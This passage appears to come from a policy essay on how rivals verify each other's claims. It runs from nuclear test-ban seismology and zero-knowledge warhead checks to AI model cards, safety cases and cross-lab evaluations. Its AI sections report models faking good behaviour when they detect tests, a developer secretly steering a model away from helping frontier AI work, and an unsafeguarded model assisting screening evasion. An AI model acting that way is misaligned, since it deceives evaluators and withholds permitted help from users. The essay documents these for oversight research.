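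Most of the signals in these tests came from natural earthquakes, which no government had a reason to hide. The scientists could therefore settle technical disagreements, such as how to measure a wave and what to call it, before conflicting interests got in the way. The data were also useful outside arms control. During the third test, which began in 1995 and involved more than 50 countries, the US Geological Survey used the group's bulletins to improve its own earthquake reports.

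### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

Small Soviet explosions were easiest to detect from inside the Soviet Union, but the American and Soviet governments had not agreed on any stations there. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. By July American scientists had placed instruments in the hills near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) called this the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site.

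NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the first year's cost as $2.4 million. NRDC wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a complete ban on testing, which the Reagan administration opposed. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites near the Nevada test site only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the government's preferred measuring device. The Soviet side replied that this was the wrong delegation to attend a test and demonstration. NRDC went ahead with choosing the American sites without the visit.

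The Soviet side also set off chemical explosions of known size near its test site. These were valuable because the two governments were arguing about how large the Soviet nuclear tests had been. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reviewed the technical arguments about test bans. Its *Executive Summary* reproduces the recording of one of the chemical explosions, made 255 kilometres away. The explosion was equivalent to only ten tons of TNT, but it shows up clearly even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

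### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, more than eleven times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments promised to respect the limit, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty. In 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

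To estimate an explosion's *yield*, or energy, seismologists measure the size of a particular wave and correct it for distance to get a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into kilotons, using a relationship worked out from American and French explosions of known yield. The Americans had calibrated this relationship for Nevada, where the deep rock is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the Soviet site is old, cold and solid, so it transmits waves strongly. From far away, a Soviet explosion therefore looked bigger than a Nevada explosion with the same yield, and anyone who used the Nevada relationship without a correction would overestimate the yield.

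This error was systematic, so it would not average out over many tests. There was also random error, which seismologists express as a factor. With a factor of 2, the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, the factors that the technology office gives lead to these ranges:

| Method | Factor | Likely range (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
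| Seismic methods in official use | 2 | 75–300 |
| Newer seismic methods at the Soviet site | 1.5 | 100–225 |
| Seismic methods at the Nevada site | 1.3 | 115–195 |

A Soviet planner could not have relied on a factor of 2 uncertainty to hide cheating. Nobody can predict which way the random error will fall, and every extra test above the limit adds another chance of a reading that is plainly too high. If each illegal test had a 30% chance of producing such a reading, three tests would have a 66% chance of producing at least one.

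About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many exceeded the limit. One would expect this if both countries sometimes tested right at 150 kilotons, because the estimates for about half of such tests should be slightly high. The comparison was a good check on the accusation that the Soviets had exceeded the limit, since the Americans knew the actual yields of their own tests.

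### Measuring each other's explosions

The Reagan administration wanted to measure large Soviet tests at the test site with a device called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens. Technicians can calculate the yield from this rate and the properties of the rock. The administration put CORRTEX's error factor at 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons.

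CORRTEX requires foreigners and their equipment at the test site for every measurement, and it cannot detect a test the host keeps secret. Seismic stations can monitor a whole country, and the technology office thought they could also be about as accurate as CORRTEX once the Soviet site was calibrated.

At a summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try the methods on real bombs. In this Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists helped measure an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists helped measure a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, this was the first time scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had worked together.

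In its statement on the second test (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House claimed that the tests had shown its CORRTEX device to be effective and unintrusive, and should allow the Soviet Union to accept it as routine. But the same explosions were just as useful to supporters of seismology, because an on-site measurement supplies the known yield that seismologists need for calibration. The two sides could agree on the yield in kilotons without agreeing on which method the result supported. In Galison's terms, the yield was a thin description of the explosion, and it left out almost everything about the bomb.

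In June 1990 the presidents signed new rules that used both methods. Each country could inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons, and for tests above 50 kilotons it could also take on-site and seismic measurements. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and it came into force that December.

By 1990, American officials had lowered their estimates of the yields of earlier Soviet tests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) attributes the change to better geological knowledge, new methods of analysis and calibration with on-site measurements. The committee now ruled out any major violation. It could not tell whether the Soviet Union had always complied or had slightly exceeded the limit a few times, and it saw no clear military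 reason for such small violations.

The committee warned that Soviet intelligence would try to use the inspections to learn about American weapons, and complained that nobody had finished a full assessment of the danger. The rules required devices that kept the measuring equipment from picking up more than it should, and allowed American escorts to stay with Soviet inspectors at all times.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

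Protecting secrets is harder when the inspector wants to check the weapon itself. Existing treaties count deployed weapons by their missiles, submarines and bombers, but a treaty that covered warheads in storage would need a way to tell real warheads from fakes. Radiation measurements could do this, but they would also reveal the warhead's design.

One solution is an *information barrier*, a sealed instrument that takes the sensitive measurement, analyses it automatically and shows the inspector only a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) explains that the host must be sure the instrument does not leak secrets, while the inspector must be sure the light reflects a real measurement. Satisfying both is difficult because the host usually keeps the instrument between inspections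 and could tamper with it, and an inspector who helped to build it could have hidden a recorder inside.

The instrument can check an item for agreed *attributes*, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but the host then knows exactly what a fake needs to pass. Or it can compare the item with a *template*, a measurement of a warhead that both sides already accept as real. This comparison is harder to cheat, but the template contains more secrets.

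Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a way to compare two warheads without ever recording any secrets. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The host places the warhead between a neutron source and a set of detectors. The detectors need no electronics because they are tubes of gel in which passing neutrons leave bubbles that people can count.

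Suppose each detector would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the way. Behind one part of a genuine warhead, enough neutrons get through to make 700. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes that detector to neutrons until it has 300 bubbles, so after the inspection it has 300 + 700 = 1,000. Behind a thicker part of the warhead, where the count would be 400, the host preloads 600, which also gives 1,000. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector finds about 1,000 bubbles in every detector, the same count as with no warhead there.

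The counts typically vary by chance by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If someone has removed some of the plutonium and 800 neutrons register behind the first part instead of 700, the total is 1,100. The extra 100 is about three times the typical variation, so a genuine warhead would rarely produce it.

A dishonest host could prepare a second detector with a preload of 200 to match the fake. The inspector therefore decides at the last minute which detector goes with which object:

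| Object | Preload | Added by the object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Fake | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Reference warhead, detectors swapped | 200 | 700 | 900 |
| Fake, detectors swapped | 300 | 800 | 1,100 |

The host can pass off the fake only if the inspector happens to choose the first pairing, a one in two chance. If they repeat the test with newly prepared detectors, the chance falls to one in four, and after five rounds to one in 32. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%.

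*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of this with an arrangement of steel and aluminium cubes in place of a warhead. When the hidden object matched the reference, the bubble counts varied around the expected total of 1,191 as chance would predict. The team then tried four fakes. The ones with the pattern reversed, an extra steel cube or a missing steel cube stood out clearly. The fourth had aluminium in place of a single steel cube, and a genuine object would have given a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time. Philippe and colleagues thought that a difference this small called for repeated tests or a stricter standard. The experiment used no plutonium and only one angle and one neutron energy, so it supports the principle more than it shows how well a real inspection would work.

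A panel from two American weapons laboratories found that the method proves only that the objects are alike (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). If the host presented only empty containers, they would all match, so at least one object has to be a warhead that the inspector trusts for some other reason. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* proposes using a weapon that inspectors pick at random during an unannounced visit to a missile base, since a country is unlikely to keep fakes on its working missiles. Both sides would then guard it together.

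The panel also noticed that the method protects the secret only if nothing goes wrong. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the bare preloads, 300 bubbles in one place and 600 in another, which together form a negative image of the warhead. Even a slight misalignment could reveal its edges. Philippe and colleagues see some benefit in this, since a host who cheats risks giving away information, but an honest host could also lose secrets in an accident. Marleau and colleagues suggested emptying all the detectors into one box before counting, so that the inspector could see that a count was wrong but not where it came from. They weren't sure this would remove the leak entirely.

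Despite decades of research, nobody has yet settled on a complete method for verifying nuclear warheads without exposing secrets, according to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*.

### When a report can be believed

The technology office's *Executive Summary* describes the cautious assumption behind most arms control, which is that the other side would cheat if it were confident of not being caught. A report from such a party is believable when it would expect to lose more by lying than it would gain:

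*pL* > *g*

Here *p* is the chance that others discover the misreport, *L* is the penalty if they do, and *g* is the gain from misreporting. The formula assumes the cheater keeps *g* even when caught. Unlike the drug companies' inequality, which was about whether to join a pool, this one is about whether to believe what a member puts into it.

Philippe and colleagues' calculations give a value for *p*. In an inspection of ten objects, one of them the trusted reference, a host could present nine fakes with nine matching preloads. The inspector has a one in ten chance of pairing the reference with its own preload, in which case everything matches and the host escapes detection. Suppose the detectors miss a wrong pairing 10% of the time. The host's chance of escape is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so *p* is 0.81.

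Suppose, in invented units, that the host gains 20 by passing off the fakes and loses 50 if caught. The expected penalty is 0.81 × 50 = 40.5, well above 20, so the inspector has good reason to believe a result that shows no fakes. The host would be better off cheating only if *p* fell below 0.4.

If the host can rig the detectors so that they always show 1,000, *p* falls to zero and no penalty is large enough. The inspector then needs a more than 40% chance of discovering the rigging. In Philippe and colleagues' plan, the host makes a large batch of detectors, and the inspector chooses which ones to use and takes others home to test. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* reverses the roles. The inspector makes the detectors and keeps a private record of how each one scatters laser light, so it can identify a substitute, and the host can take some of them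 apart to look for anything hidden. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with the same distrust more simply by letting the observed country inspect the other side's aircraft before the flight or supply the aircraft itself, as Bucknall and colleagues note.

False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because a government that faces accusations even when it keeps to the limit has less reason to keep to it. If the instrument wrongly flags an honest party with probability *f*, that party still expects to lose *fL*, so it is better off being honest only when (*p* − *f*)*L* exceeds *g*. With *f* at 0.5, honesty would reduce the expected loss of the host in the example by only 0.31 × 50 = 15.5, and the host would do better to cheat. American estimates of Soviet yields had this weakness before calibration.

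Rules can also reduce the gain from cheating by making it expensive. The Senate committee considered whether the Soviet Union might hide a 300-kiloton test by muffling the explosion in a huge underground cavity. Because inspectors could visit any test above 35 kilotons, the cavity would have to make the explosion look no larger than 35 kilotons, rather than 150 as before. The committee thought that digging such a cavity would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that somebody might still notice. Soviet weapon designers could use legal tests to learn most of what they needed to know.

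### Political will and the instruments

A sceptic could say that the instruments made little difference, because governments sign treaties only when they want to, however good the instruments are. Both countries seem to have kept roughly to the 150-kiloton limit for years while American officials insisted that nobody could verify it. The James Martin Center describes the Joint Verification Experiment as a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The technology office observes that people's standards for verification depend partly on how much they want the treaty, and describes the two treaties of the 1970s as unratified "ostensibly because they cannot be adequately verified".

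The later history of the test ban supports the sceptic more strongly. The Group of Scientific Experts started work in 1976, but governments did not open negotiations on a complete ban until 1994. They finished the treaty in 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The monitoring system has matured since then, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. But the treaty was still not in force in September 2026, when Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) marked its anniversary.

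Some evidence suggests that the instruments also influenced politics. *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the NRDC project by Amramina and Pilipenko, argues that the scientists got stalled negotiations moving by demonstrating the methods and showing that the accusations against the Soviet Union were mistaken. NRDC itself reported that the project had impressed several moderate members of Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funds for all but the smallest nuclear tests, the first time it had passed a binding moratorium. Congress dropped the measure shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland, so the vote influenced the debate more than the testing itself.

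These accounts come from people who admired the project or ran it. The Senate committee, which had less reason to flatter the scientists, said the Senate had long refused to approve the 1974 treaty because of uncertain yield estimates and fears of Soviet cheating. Some senators may have used the uncertainty as an excuse, but that became harder after 1988, and nobody voted against the treaty.

The treaties also fit what instruments could do at the time. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water. Experts had agreed in 1958 that they could readily detect explosions in the air and the sea. The treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to identify. When governments later wanted a complete ban, they could adopt a monitoring system that the Group of Scientific Experts had spent two decades designing. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the ban,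 credits the group with keeping the idea alive when governments were unwilling to negotiate.

Political will seems to have decided whether and when governments signed, but the instruments affected what they could sign. The monitoring system has outlasted the political will that created it, and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* includes a proposal to separate the system from the treaty so that it can survive even if the treaty never comes into force. Rivals who don't yet want an agreement can therefore benefit from building the instruments early. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for AI, and think verification research is one of the safer subjects for rival states to work on together.

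### Six conditions for sharing between rivals

The cases from natural history, physics, climate policy, medicine and arms control suggest six conditions under which rivals can share an artifact and rely on it. Several conditions were usually present at once, so no case shows how much any one of them matters. Some of the best evidence comes from cases where a condition was missing.

1. Each party can use the artifact alone. Biologists at Berkeley took what they needed from the museum's drawers without explaining their theories, Hungary built its own pollution model from RAINS, and seismologists used the test-ban data to study earthquakes.

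2. Anyone can check part of it. The Norwegian geometers could recount the curves without learning string theory, and stations outside the Soviet Union could record its explosions. Doctors who relied on journals had no such check on antidepressant trials, and the journals misled them.

3. It reveals less than it is worth. The Soviet government reported the sulphur crossing its border but kept the map of its industry to itself. An explosion's yield gives away little about the bomb, and the preloaded detectors are an attempt to reveal even less about a warhead.

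4. Each party gains. The SNP map protected drug companies from having to buy licences, and the museum's swaps gave both sides an animal they wanted more than the one they gave up. The carbon budget offered no country a reason to accept a smaller share, and governments never agreed on how to divide it.

5. Others are likely to discover a misreport, and the penalty is high. Drug companies gave fuller records to the FDA, which could refuse to approve their drugs, than to journals. Public registration made missing trial results easy to spot, but many sponsors still failed to post them. The museum managed without this condition because its collectors had little reason to lie.

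6. A custodian maintains it. Grinnell did this for the museum, IIASA for RAINS and a non-profit company for the SNP map. A commission in Vienna now runs the test-ban monitoring system. The geometers and physicists needed no custodian to compare a single number, so this condition probably matters most when the artifact has to last.

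## Model cards, system cards and safety cases as common forms

Any rival can read a published system card and use it for its own purposes, so cards easily meet the first condition. Relying on what a card reports is harder for a rival, and the form's inventors were not writing for rivals.

### How the card grew

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a page or two to accompany each trained model. The card would state what the model was for and report its errors separately for groups such as older men or younger women, because a model that works well on average can still fail badly for some people. One of their examples was a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. A model card's most obvious reader was someone deciding whether to use the model.

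OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins its assessment of the most severe risks on page 71, after covering health advice, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, and whether the model fakes good behaviour when it detects a possible test. Nearly 30 pages deal with how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Despite its length, the card can help customers, but it also presents the company's case for releasing the model, so it is of interest to regulators, outside testers and competitors.

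Readers of a card can influence the developer that published it. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that in a narrow set of cases it would secretly alter requests and steer the model away from helping people develop frontier AI models. The public reacted fiercely, and within 48 hours Anthropic had dropped the secrecy, so that users could see when an older model was answering instead, and amended the card. Few cases connect a card so directly to a change in what a developer does. But Anthropic seems to have been responding to angry customers, and the episode did not make any rival more careful.

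Each developer also decides when to correct its own cards. The day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model.

### Data Cards inside one company

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) extended the idea to datasets in *Data Cards* and explicitly called their documents boundary objects. Over two years they helped 12 teams at Google write 22 cards. Their template covers 31 subjects, with questions about each at several levels of detail. For example, teams first state whether the dataset contains sensitive personal attributes, then whether they collected them on purpose, and finally why. A policy specialist and an engineer can use the same card for different decisions without agreeing on what matters most.

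One card described 100,000 labelled boxes around people in photographs. It showed that nearly 40% of the labels for perceived age were "unknown", and the company's reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable. The discussion that followed revealed that many of the unknowns came from tiny boxes, as 30% of the boxes covered less than 1% of the picture. The team then added a section on box sizes to the card. Another team had to settle what it meant by "perceived gender" when writing its card.

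Some teams also copied a finished card for a similar dataset, errors included, instead of starting from the template. They deleted questions that seemed irrelevant, or wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. Pushkarna and colleagues found that they needed reviewers and a scoring guide, much as Grinnell's collectors had a director who rejected bad labels.

The study is good evidence that a common form helps people with different jobs understand one another, but much weaker evidence that it helps rivals do so. The reviewers who noticed the unknown ages worked for the same company as the people who made the dataset, so they could ask them about it, and disclosing the 40% figure didn't lose anyone a sale. Other organisations later adopted similar cards, so the form can spread between companies, but this doesn't show that companies would trust what their competitors write in it.

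### Biological weapons in four developers' documents

The large American developers all report on whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models eight days apart in November 2026. Mowshowitz quotes the main biological results for Anthropic's model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and an outside test, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), cover OpenAI's. Google DeepMind published its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier, and DeepSeek's report on its R1 model dates from January 2025, so some of the differences between these reports may reflect how quickly the practice has changed.

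| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | People using the model on two design problems | Separate tests for two thresholds, exploratory tests, an outside test | Scenarios of harm, from literature, case studies and experts | No weapons test |
| Comparison | Estimated effort without the model; an earlier model | Earlier models; unpublished laboratory results | What an attacker could do without the model | None |
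| Threshold | CB-2: stands in for scarce experts on new weapons | High: helps a novice. Critical: see below | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Conclusion | Below CB-2 | High | Threshold not reached | None |

OpenAI's lower threshold is almost the same as Anthropic's CB-1. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined "High" as giving someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. The upper thresholds differ more. OpenAI's "Critical" covered a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, but also one that can make a known agent from start to finish without human help. A model that ran a laboratory by itself could therefore be Critical for OpenAI without reaching Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns new weapons.

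The two companies' tests reflect this difference. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, using three harmless organisms. In another test, the model had to predict the results of 21 real, unpublished experiments by seven academics. Anthropic instead gave teams of people 16 hours to work on a problem with Mythos 5.2. One of its two scenarios involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new.

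Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have met the threshold. Without that, a competitor can see that the numbers rose but not how close the model came to the threshold. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version of Google's framework was the fourth in two years.

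Google puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading and asks about expected harm, which depends on what the model can do, who might attack and how often. It calls its estimates highly uncertain. Two companies could get identical test scores and reach opposite conclusions because one expects more attackers.

The word "High" can mean different things. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI had earlier given its ChatGPT agent the same rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice. So a reader can't tell from OpenAI's "High" and Google's "not reached" which model is more dangerous.

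Developers occasionally report the same test under different names. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 reports a "VCT" result, short for Virology Capabilities Test, while OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting". Both appear to be derived from questions that SecureBio helped to write. A reader would still need to know how each company scored the answers and set up its model before comparing the results.

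DeepSeek's original R1 report was about training and performance. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly they explained their context, and gave the R1 report 0.22. A report from Mistral, a French company, got the same score, and DeepSeek's V3 report got 0.56, so R1's low score can't be explained simply by its developer being Chinese.

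### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why companies might disclose information voluntarily, even though publishing a poor result helps their competitors. Suppose five companies have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers know these scores but not which company has which, and they value each model according to the safety they expect. Each company can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't lie, because customers can check any published score.

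| Companies still silent | Average score among them | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40 and 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20 and 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

The best companies publish because customers would otherwise assume they are average. This lowers the average among the companies that haven't published, so the next best company publishes too. Even without a law requiring disclosure, customers eventually assume the worst, correctly, about any company that publishes nothing.

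Now suppose customers can't check the scores. The company with 20 can claim 100, and customers know it can, so they ignore all such claims and value every model at 60. The company that really scored 100 gains nothing by saying so. Silence no longer looks suspicious, because a silent company may be as safe as one that makes claims. Penalties for lying can make claims somewhat informative again, as in warhead inspections, but only if others are likely enough to discover a lie.

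Silence also becomes ambiguous if some companies never ran the test, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose five of ten companies have no result and would average 60 if they tested, while the other five have the scores above. If the companies with 20 and 40 also stay silent, the average of all seven silent companies is (5 × 60 + 20 + 40) / 7, or about 51. The company with 40 therefore does better by staying silent, and the process stops there. AI developers largely choose their own tests, so a missing result may mean that the company never ran the test. Drug companies could similarly leave out trials until registration made the gaps visible.

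Publishing can also hurt a company if it teaches competitors something useful. In the original example, if that harm equaled 15 points, the company with 40 points would not publish, since publishing would raise its value by only 10.

### Making the cards easier to check

Most published AI results are closer to the second case than the first. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for *Evaluation Cards*, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum answer length or how random the model's answers were. Some of these settings may exist in documents the collection missed. Where both developers and outsiders had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained on average 0% of the basic settings,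 compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' records.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 groups of results that allowed a comparison between organisations, the results differed by more than 5%, the threshold Ghosh and colleagues used. Different settings and random variation can both produce such gaps, so nobody can tell whether a report was wrong without knowing the settings. Results reported only by the developer were much rarer for safety benchmarks than for general ones.

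An Evaluation Card gathers the scattered information about a result and marks what is missing. For instance, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to a particular set of 500 problems, a subset of them, and a rule for counting correct answers. Researchers see the missing settings by name, while policymakers read in plain language that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. This is very close to Star's idea of one object with a common version and more precise local ones. However, the cards give no grades, and the only consequence for a developer that leaves fields blank is that readers notice.

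An audit card records who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work, along with the justifications, assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports, which averaged 0.86 out of 2 overall, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on the integrity of the process, including payment. The scores measure openness rather than quality, so a report could get full marks for the review item by stating that there was no review and explaining why.

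SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why access matters. On October 26, 2026, three weeks before release, its staff received several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. A tester with only the finished product would have missed the problem, because the versions with full safeguards refused throughout.

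State laws are beginning to add penalties and outside checks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and outside evaluators' role, which they can do in a system card. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions.

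New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will also require developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

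In the disclosure example, California's fines make lying more expensive, and Illinois's audits could make it more likely to be detected. But California lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds, so Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical would still mean different things even if an auditor confirmed that each company had followed its own framework.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A model card or system card can list test results without such an argument. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed.

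Some AI safety researchers have proposed safety cases as boundary objects between basic science, applied science and government. Applied scientists would build the case from tests and experiments. Basic researchers would look for assumptions that nobody can yet justify and try to supply the missing theory, while officials would use the case to write standards and check that companies meet them. The proposal is based on nuclear engineering, where American regulators ask designers of new reactors to show a theoretical core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year, and everyone can work towards that figure in their own way. The proposal's supporters admit that no one can yet make a robust safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. The proposed boundary object is therefore still mostly an aspiration, whereas Star thought that such objects come out of work people are already doing together.

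Anthropic's August report comes fairly close to being a safety case. It makes eight main claims about the risk from misaligned models, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A critic can dispute one claim without disputing the rest, which is much easier than arguing with an overall rating of "low". But one supporting claim is based on experience with earlier Anthropic models, and competitors don't have that experience or most of the records of it.

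Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice behind it. In aviation, engineers develop the safety argument from the first design decisions until the aircraft retires, and they base it on those decisions as well as on test results. AI safety cases have mostly focused on release, when a developer argues that its tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues also found a published template that gives evidence for a claim about cyberattacks without an argument connecting the two. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made.

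They want to improve AI safety cases rather than abandon them, and they acknowledge that some recent work does discuss development. Their criticism is persuasive for a company trying to make its own model safe, but the remedy has a drawback between rivals. A case that covered a model's whole life would have to explain how the developer trained it and which methods the developer rejected, and these are among the things a competitor would most like to know. The developer may therefore want to redact more of the case as the argument improves.

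### Under the six conditions

Each party can use model cards, system cards and safety cases on its own, and their value usually outweighs what they reveal, because the developer decides what to include. That control also makes them hard to check. A competitor can test a released model, but it can't repeat an exercise on a version the developer never released. Outside testers such as SecureBio can check part of a card if the developer gives them access.

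Competitors can learn from a developer's card for free, but the developer benefits only if customers or regulators reward openness. Penalties are also weak. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so damage to its reputation is probably the larger deterrent. No common custodian exists, though the coalition behind Evaluation Cards could become one for test results. Each developer still sets its own thresholds.

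For now, rivals have more reason to believe a card's bad news than its good news. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It had little obvious reason to invent this increase. Even bad news needs careful reading, though, because a warning about a model's dangerous capabilities also advertises them. A common form can help rivals understand each other's claims, but a reassuring result needs a check that the developer reporting it doesn't control.

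## Evaluations as tests that rivals can run on each other

A competitor could provide that check by running its own tests on the developer's model. It has the skill and, unlike an evaluator whom the developer pays, would benefit from finding a fault. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Some of their results conflicted, probably because the two companies designed their tests differently.

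### What two laboratories have to agree on

An evaluation has five main parts. The *task set* is the questions or jobs that testers give the model. The *way of prompting* is how they word and format each task, including any standing instructions. Testers also decide which *tools* the model may use, such as a web browser. A *scoring rule* turns the answers into a number, and a *threshold* is the score at which somebody is supposed to act.

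Suppose a developer gives a model 100 laboratory problems and plans to add safeguards if it solves at least half. The model always solves 30 of them. It has a 30% chance of solving each of another 40 every time it tries. Of the last 30, it gets 10 wrong and refuses to answer 20. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score | Threshold |
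|---|---|---|---|
| One try per problem | (30 + 0.3 × 40) / 100 | 42% | Not reached |
| Three tries, any success counts | (30 + 0.657 × 40) / 100 | 56% | Reached |
| One try, refusals left out | 42 / 80 | 52.5% | Reached |

The 0.657 is the chance of at least one success in three tries, or 1 − 0.7³. Every row uses the same model, but only two include the extra safeguards.

Two laboratories that want comparable scores need the same tasks, tools and scoring rule. Prompting is harder to standardize, because a format that suits one company's model may work poorly for another's. The laboratories can give every model identical prompts or give each model the prompts that suit it best, as long as they both follow the same policy. Using the best prompts for each model is safer when testing for dangerous abilities, since a low score should mean that the model can't do the task rather than that the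 tester prompted it badly. Thresholds can differ if the laboratories only want to compare scores.

### The exchange of 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on models the other had released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models that would have interfered with the tests. They published their reports that August.

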